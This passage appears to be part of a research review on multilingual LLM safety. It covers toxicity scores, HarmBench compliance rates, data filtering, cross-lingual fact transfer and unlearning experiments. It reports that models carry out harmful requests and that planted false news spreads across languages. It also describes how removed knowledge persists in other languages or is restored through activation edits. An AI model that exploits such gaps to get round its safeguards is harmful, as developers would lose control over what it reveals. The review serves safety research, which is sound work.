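Jain and colleagues tested 62 models in up to 17 languages with their multilingual prompts, which they designed to range from harmless to very toxic. Each model wrote ten continuations per prompt, and Perspective scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Across all languages, base models averaged 0.281, and models with further training scored clearly lower.

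The comparisons between versions of one model are more useful, since both versions share the same pretraining:

| Model | Prompt language | Average toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | German, English, Spanish, French | 0.298 | 50.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | German, English, Spanish, French | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Swallow 7B, base | Japanese | 0.311 | 52.0% |
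| Swallow 7B, instruction-trained | Japanese | 0.159 | 45.4% |
| OpenHathi 7B, base | Hindi | 0.328 | 46.0% |
| Airavata, instruction-trained | Hindi | 0.186 | 36.4% |

Further training nearly eliminated toxic continuations in Llama 2, although its corpus was the same. Some of the drop may come from the chat version refusing to continue toxic text. Swallow improved much less. Its average toxicity halved, but nearly half of the prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. The effect of further training therefore depends a lot on what it involves.

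Model size also affects how much toxic text a model writes. The models in the Pythia family share the same training data, but the larger ones wrote more toxic text than the smallest, up to about 2.8 billion parameters, where the increase levelled off. Models trained on the same corpus can therefore differ in how much toxic text they produce, even without further training.

The multilingual models wrote the least toxic text in Russian and Dutch and some of the most in Hindi and Czech. Jain and colleagues suspect that Hindi has too little training text and safety training. Dutch and Czech output differed even though Jain and colleagues had found almost no toxic text in either language's part of mC4. The models may have used other corpora, and Perspective may score the two languages differently. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective is biased against German, so a high score for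 German output would be particularly hard to interpret.

As with web pages, longer continuations are more likely to count as toxic. GPT-3.5 wrote 524 characters on average, and the smallest model in the Bloomz family wrote 96. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training against toxicity shortened responses to toxic prompts and left some empty. But the number of toxic words per thousand tokens also fell, so the shorter length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

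### Models built for one country or region

Swallow, OpenHathi, Airavata and the Dutch GEITje are models for national languages, but their developers made them by further training models that had been trained mostly on English. So none of them shows what a purely national corpus would do.

GEITje produced at least one toxic continuation for only 7% of prompts. The toxicity of its output was almost unrelated to that of the prompt (a correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.65 for base models in general). Jain and colleagues take this as a sign of better safeguards. Broken or repetitive output could produce the same pattern, so someone should read the continuations before crediting the Dutch training text.

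*Apertus* compares the chat version of the Swiss model with chat versions of several others from Europe and the Middle East. The toxicity test uses about a tenth of RealToxicityPrompts, with Meta's Llama Guard as the judge. HarmBench measures how often a model carries out harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime or chemical weapons.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Harmful requests carried out |
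|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B (European languages) | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison | 0.4% | 38.1% |
| Teuken 7B (EU languages) | 0.5% | 45.3% |
| Minerva 7B (Italian and English) | 1.3% | 33.9% |
| ALLaM 7B (Arabic and English) | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Salamandra 7B (European languages) | 4.2% | 14.5% |

The chat versions of Apertus score very well on toxicity tests even though the training data contains many offensive words. The developers filtered part of the corpus, but the chat versions also received further training, and the report gives no toxicity scores for the base versions, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

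The test is fairly lenient. Jain and colleagues found that Perspective was better than an earlier version of Llama Guard at detecting open insults and hate speech, so some rude continuations may have passed. The test is also entirely in English. The developers ran a separate safety test in 12 languages, which did not include German. The larger Apertus model's scores for explicit content varied little across them, from 45 in Serbian to 52 in Thai, with English at 50 (lower is better).

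The two columns also show that a model's toxicity has little to do with whether it refuses dangerous requests. Teuken rarely wrote toxic text but carried out almost half of the harmful requests, while Salamandra had the highest toxicity in the table but carried out only about one in seven. A low toxicity score is therefore no evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge or would refuse to share it.

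### Why facts are harder to replace than tone

Much of what a model needs to insult someone is in harmless text. If it has learned ordinary German, knows what a football club is and has seen a few quarrels, it can call a rival club's fans idiots, even if a filter removed every comment that did so. That may be why Longpre and colleagues had to remove so much of C4 to halve the toxicity.

A change of tone can't give a model a technical fact it lacks. A model that has never seen the warning about mixing bleach and ammonia has to get it from later training or the prompt, or work it out from other chemistry. Deep Ignorance removed 8% to 9% of the documents, which was enough to lower the fill-in score on biological threats to about chance.

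O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity. They suggest that training on harmful text can make a model safer only when the problem is a tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They call this speculation, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of filter on the same model.

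Filtering out toxic text and filtering out hazardous knowledge may also affect later training differently. Li and colleagues found toxicity harder to correct in models that had trained on less toxic text. But when Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, they could still train the models to behave as intended on medical questions. A developer may therefore be able to remove hazardous knowledge without losing control over how the model handles the subject.

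However, further training can weaken a model's toxicity correction, as it can other safeguards added after pretraining. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training removed much of the correction's effect, even when nobody intended it to. Toxic text in the corpus therefore matters more for a model that anyone can download and retrain, such as Apertus, than for a chatbot that stays under its developer's control.

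## Does hazardous knowledge learned in one language surface in another?

Hazardous knowledge learned in one language probably does surface in another, though often in a weakened form. The available experiments use invented facts, false news and school chemistry instead of real hazards. In models trained from scratch on two languages, training on a fact in one language helped with questions in the second only 1% to 6% as much as training on it in the second language. In a larger model that already knew many languages, false news taught in one major language often appeared in more than 40% of answers in another.

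Developers seldom train a national model on the national language alone. Gold and colleagues describe ELMOD as a German-first model, but its training data is 45% German, 45% English and 10% code. The English text comes from DCLM, the corpus that also supplied most of the text for the Deep Ignorance models. Gold and colleagues list no step that screens this English text for hazards.

Suppose ELMOD's English text explained what happens when someone mixes bleach with ammonia and its German text never mentioned it. A user who asks in English can get the answer without any transfer between languages. Transfer determines only whether a user who asks in German gets it too. The same holds in reverse if only the German text contains the explanation. So German text without hazardous knowledge can't cancel out what a model learns from the English text, and transfer can only make that knowledge available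 in German too.

### What crosses over during pretraining

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, 2026) measured transfer directly with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed documents stating these facts into the training text of bilingual models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in different combinations. They then used multiple-choice questions to test what the models had learned.

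For each language A, they fitted a line to the results:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B + error

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B, and β_A and β_B are the gains in accuracy from one more appearance in each. The transfer score is 100 × β_B / β_A, averaged over both directions. A score of 100% means that an appearance in the other language raises accuracy as much as one in the language of the question, and 0% means that it doesn't raise accuracy at all.

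Models with 360 million parameters scored 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%. Two common methods for bringing languages closer together during training raised the English–Arabic score to only about 2.5%.

Even weak transfer can matter if the other language has enough text. At these rates, 10,000 English documents containing a fact would teach it to a model about as well as 90 to 590 documents in the language of the question. This estimate is rough because accuracy rises more slowly after the first few hundred appearances, and the experiment stopped at 1,000 appearances.

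Gaber and colleagues traced much of the barrier to transfer between languages to their use of different tokens. They trained models on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens, and the transfer score was −2.6%, effectively zero. When they tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its counterpart in the other copy, the score rose to 82.7%. Shared tokens aren't sufficient for real languages, however. Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents raised the English–Arabic score only to 12.6%.

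None of these models learned German. Transfer may be stronger between German and English than between English and Arabic, since German and English share an alphabet and many technical names.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a developer who filters one language. They further trained an English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian from FineWeb2, mixing in some English so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned. They chose 500 true facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, and in the strictest version removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the facts' subjects. Anything the model then knew about those subjects in Persian should have come from English.

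Most facts the model had learned in English did not carry over. Facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world, which are far rarer in English text, hardly transferred, though those mentioned more often fared better. Transfer looked much larger than it was when the wrong answers were easy to rule out, because a model can match an Iranian name with an Iranian city without knowing the fact.

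Oji and colleagues also tried removing only the Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer. This didn't eliminate the knowledge, presumably because the surrounding text still held clues. A filter for hazardous knowledge could fail in the same way if it deletes explicit instructions but leaves discussions of them.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through its training and found that recall depended mainly on how often a fact appeared, whatever the language. The model could also recall some facts in non-English languages where they were rare, mostly through transfer from English. This happened especially with facts involving names.

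### False news in nine languages

*Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety* (Lu and Koehn, 2024) found much more transfer in a model that had already been trained on many languages. Lu and Koehn added a false claim to summaries of 100 real news stories. In a summary about an exhibition of AI art at a New York museum, for example, the false claim was that some works contained hidden messages meant to influence visitors.

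GPT-4o expanded each real summary into 100 articles and each false one into 20. Lu and Koehn then translated the false articles into four high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text (German, French, Chinese and Russian), and four low-resource ones (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian).

The researchers trained nine copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B on 10,000 real articles and 2,000 false ones. The real articles were always in English, while the false ones were in a different language for each copy. This imitates a developer who has cleaned the English data but missed harmful text in another language. The researchers then asked each copy 100 questions about the false claims, in all nine languages, and used GPT-4 to check whether the answers repeated those claims.

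The models repeated at least 60 of the 100 claims when the question was in the same language as the false articles. When the question was in a different language, they often repeated more than 40 if both languages were high-resource, and typically more than 20 if either was low-resource. A model trained only on the real news repeated almost none.

Hausa was the clearest case of knowledge staying in one language. The model repeated 82 claims when asked in Hausa and at most 11 when asked in any other language. Lu and Koehn also write that every source language led to at least 20 false answers in English, which can't be true of Hausa if the maximum of 11 is right.

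The experiment probably makes transfer look easier than it would be for an isolated technical fact. The model had been trained on 100 accurate English articles about each story, so it had already learned about the people and places in the false version. The questions also contained hints. For example, the model was asked what controversial discovery someone had made about the artworks.

### Knowing a fact without being able to express it

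The language of the answer explains part of the gap between these results. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers each, in English, German, Chinese, Russian or Turkish. The table shows scores out of 100 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B after it learned the facts in English. The last column shows how much each score rose when Xiang and colleagues told the model to answer in English instead of the language of the question.

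| Language of the question | Score when answering in that language | Gain from answering in English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | – |
| German | 11 | +61 |
| Russian | 15 | +30 |
| Chinese | 14 | +29 |
| Turkish | 10 | +27 |

The last column shows that the model understood the German questions and could find most of the facts it had learned in English, but had trouble putting them into German. The ordinary scores alone would suggest that German speakers are no better able to reach the English knowledge than Chinese speakers. When the model had learned the facts in German, it scored 16 on English questions, and answering in German raised the score by 33.

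Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They taught three families of small models invented facts in one of 27 languages and tested them in 174 combinations of language and script. Training raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.82 when the models were tested in the language they were trained in. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

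Lu and Koehn let their models answer in any language, and the models often chose English, which probably helps explain their high transfer rates. Gaber and colleagues had their models choose among answers in the language of the question, so their scores of 1% to 6% may understate how much of the knowledge learned in the other language a model can access. A user who reads both languages, or has a translation program, faces less of a barrier than those scores suggest.

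The tests by Skow and colleagues also give no sign that facts learned in German are unusually likely to stay in German. In all three model families, German was among the ten languages whose facts spread best to other languages, and in two of the families it ranked above English.

### Removing knowledge in one language

After planting the false claims, Lu and Koehn tried to make the models unlearn them. They trained each model to assign lower probability to new versions of the false articles while preserving the real news. When the false articles had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers across all question languages.

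It worked much less well when the false articles had been in another language. The table shows how the number of false answers changed in those cases:

| Language of the removal text | Asked in English | Asked in the source language | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller drops, some increases |
| Source language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
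| 20 unrelated languages | +30% | Not given | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half source language | Almost all removed | Almost all removed | Almost all removed | Almost all removed |

Unlearning in English removed nine-tenths of the false answers when the model was tested in English, but nearly half remained in the source language. A developer who tested in English might therefore conclude that the problem was solved when it wasn't. Unlearning in 20 other languages made the problem worse outside those languages, so covering more languages is not by itself a solution.

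Lu and Koehn explain the split by how the models answer: questions in high-resource languages seem to draw on knowledge that the model can express in English, while questions in low-resource languages more often make it revert to the language of the original articles. The combined method covers both cases. It requires knowing which language the false text came from, but the model's predictions can help identify it, because the model assigns unusually high probability to the false articles in the language in which it was first trained on them.

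Xiang and colleagues removed facts about two of their 200 authors at a time and found that unlearning in one language had more effect on related languages. When a model had learned the facts in German, unlearning in German lowered its German score from 90 to 4. Unlearning in English lowered it to 49, and in Chinese only to 87. For facts learned in Turkish, which shares an alphabet with English and German but belongs to another language family, unlearning in English lowered the score by 55 points, in German by 29 and in Russian by 16.

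Three things therefore predicted how far removal would carry over: a shared script, a shared language family and how much text the model had seen in the language used for removal. The last makes removal carry over better in one direction than in the other. For facts learned in English, unlearning in German lowered the English score only from 93 to 76. Removal also carried over better between languages where the model gained more from answering in the original language, which suggests that the carry-over and the gain depend on the same internal links.

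Skow and colleagues tested three removal methods, stopping each one once the model had lost about 95% of what it had gained in the language used for removal. They then compared that model with one never trained on the facts. In this table, 100% removal means that the two models gave the correct answer the same probability when both the question and answer were in another language.

| Method | Average removal in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Knowledge left in the worst language |
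|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

RMU, the method the WMDP team used to lower scores on dangerous biology, carried over least to other languages. Knowledge survived mostly in low-resource languages, but also repeatedly in some very large ones. In general, the model lost the most knowledge during removal in the languages where it had gained the most during learning. This correlation is partly an artifact, since the gain and the loss are both calculated from the model's score after learning.

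Skow and colleagues found that unlearning the facts in more languages removed them more thoroughly but made more answers unreadable. They tested models that had learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of answers still fully revealed the facts and 3% were unreadable. These shares were 20% and 13% after unlearning in the best three languages, and 14% and 17% after unlearning in all six. Choosing a few languages for unlearning by how similarly the model represents translated sentences left 8% to 27% less knowledge in the remaining languages than choosing them at random.

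The closest experiment to dangerous technical knowledge used high-school chemistry. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer roughly 200 chemistry questions in seven languages, then tried to remove that knowledge. The last column shows the average score on history and law, which they wanted to preserve.

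| Removal | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, German | Chemistry, French | Chemistry, Hindi | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 68% | 78% | 64% | 59% |
| English only | 28% | 48% | 49% | 48% | 57% |
| Hindi only | 86% | 68% | 78% | 2% | 57% |
| English, Spanish and Portuguese, one layer | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 55% |

Unlearning in Hindi had no effect on the other languages, while unlearning in English carried over partly. The last row shows a more targeted method, which changes only one middle layer of the model. Middle layers tend to represent a sentence's meaning similarly across languages, so a change there affects all languages at once. Unlearning with German, French and Italian worked equally well. Changing a layer near the start instead cut the German history and law score from 58% to 1%, and changing one near the end left the chemistry answers intact.

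This method also worked much less completely in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama, reducing Qwen's average chemistry score from about 43% to 16%.

Li and colleagues used the same questions to teach the model, remove the knowledge and test the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether related chemistry knowledge would disappear too. They had also taught the model the answers in every language beforehand, which means the German score reflects direct teaching in German rather than transfer from English.

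### Removal compared with never having read the text

English-only unlearning can fail in German either because the model stored the knowledge separately in German or because the method blocked only English answers to English questions. Filtering the English text out of the training data avoids the second problem, so it won't necessarily fail where English-only unlearning does.

Unlearning often hides knowledge instead of deleting it, as the Deep Ignorance results suggested. Xiang and colleagues restored about 50% of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma by adjusting the models' internal activity, without showing them the facts again. Models trained on filtered data have no such hidden knowledge to restore.

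Very low scores after unlearning can mislead in the other direction. GradDiff's 110.5% means the models gave correct answers a lower probability than models that had never seen the facts. In the chemistry experiment, Llama scored 0% to 2% after unlearning, compared with 3% to 12% before it learned the answers. A model that had lost only those answers should return to about its original score, so unlearning probably damaged Llama's ability to answer chemistry questions in general.

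Removal experiments are more useful for showing which languages are linked than for estimating how much a model would learn across languages from ordinary pretraining text, which the size of an unlearning effect doesn't show. If unlearning in English affects German answers, the model must use some of the same internal mechanisms for both. German and English are among the more closely linked pairs in these studies, so hazardous text in one is more likely to affect answers in the other than the results for Arabic or Persian suggest.

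Before unlearning, Lu and Koehn's models repeated false claims in English that they had learned from German, French, Chinese and Russian articles, even though their English training text contained none of those claims. A developer who screens the English half of the training data for a model like ELMOD, but not the German half, could have the same problem.

Researchers could test this directly by training four versions of a German-English model: one with hazardous text filtered from both halves of the training data, one with only the English half filtered, one with only the German half filtered, and one unfiltered. Testing each version on WMDP questions in both languages would then show how much each half contributes. The researchers should also let the models answer in either language, since a model that fails to produce a fact in German may still state it in English.
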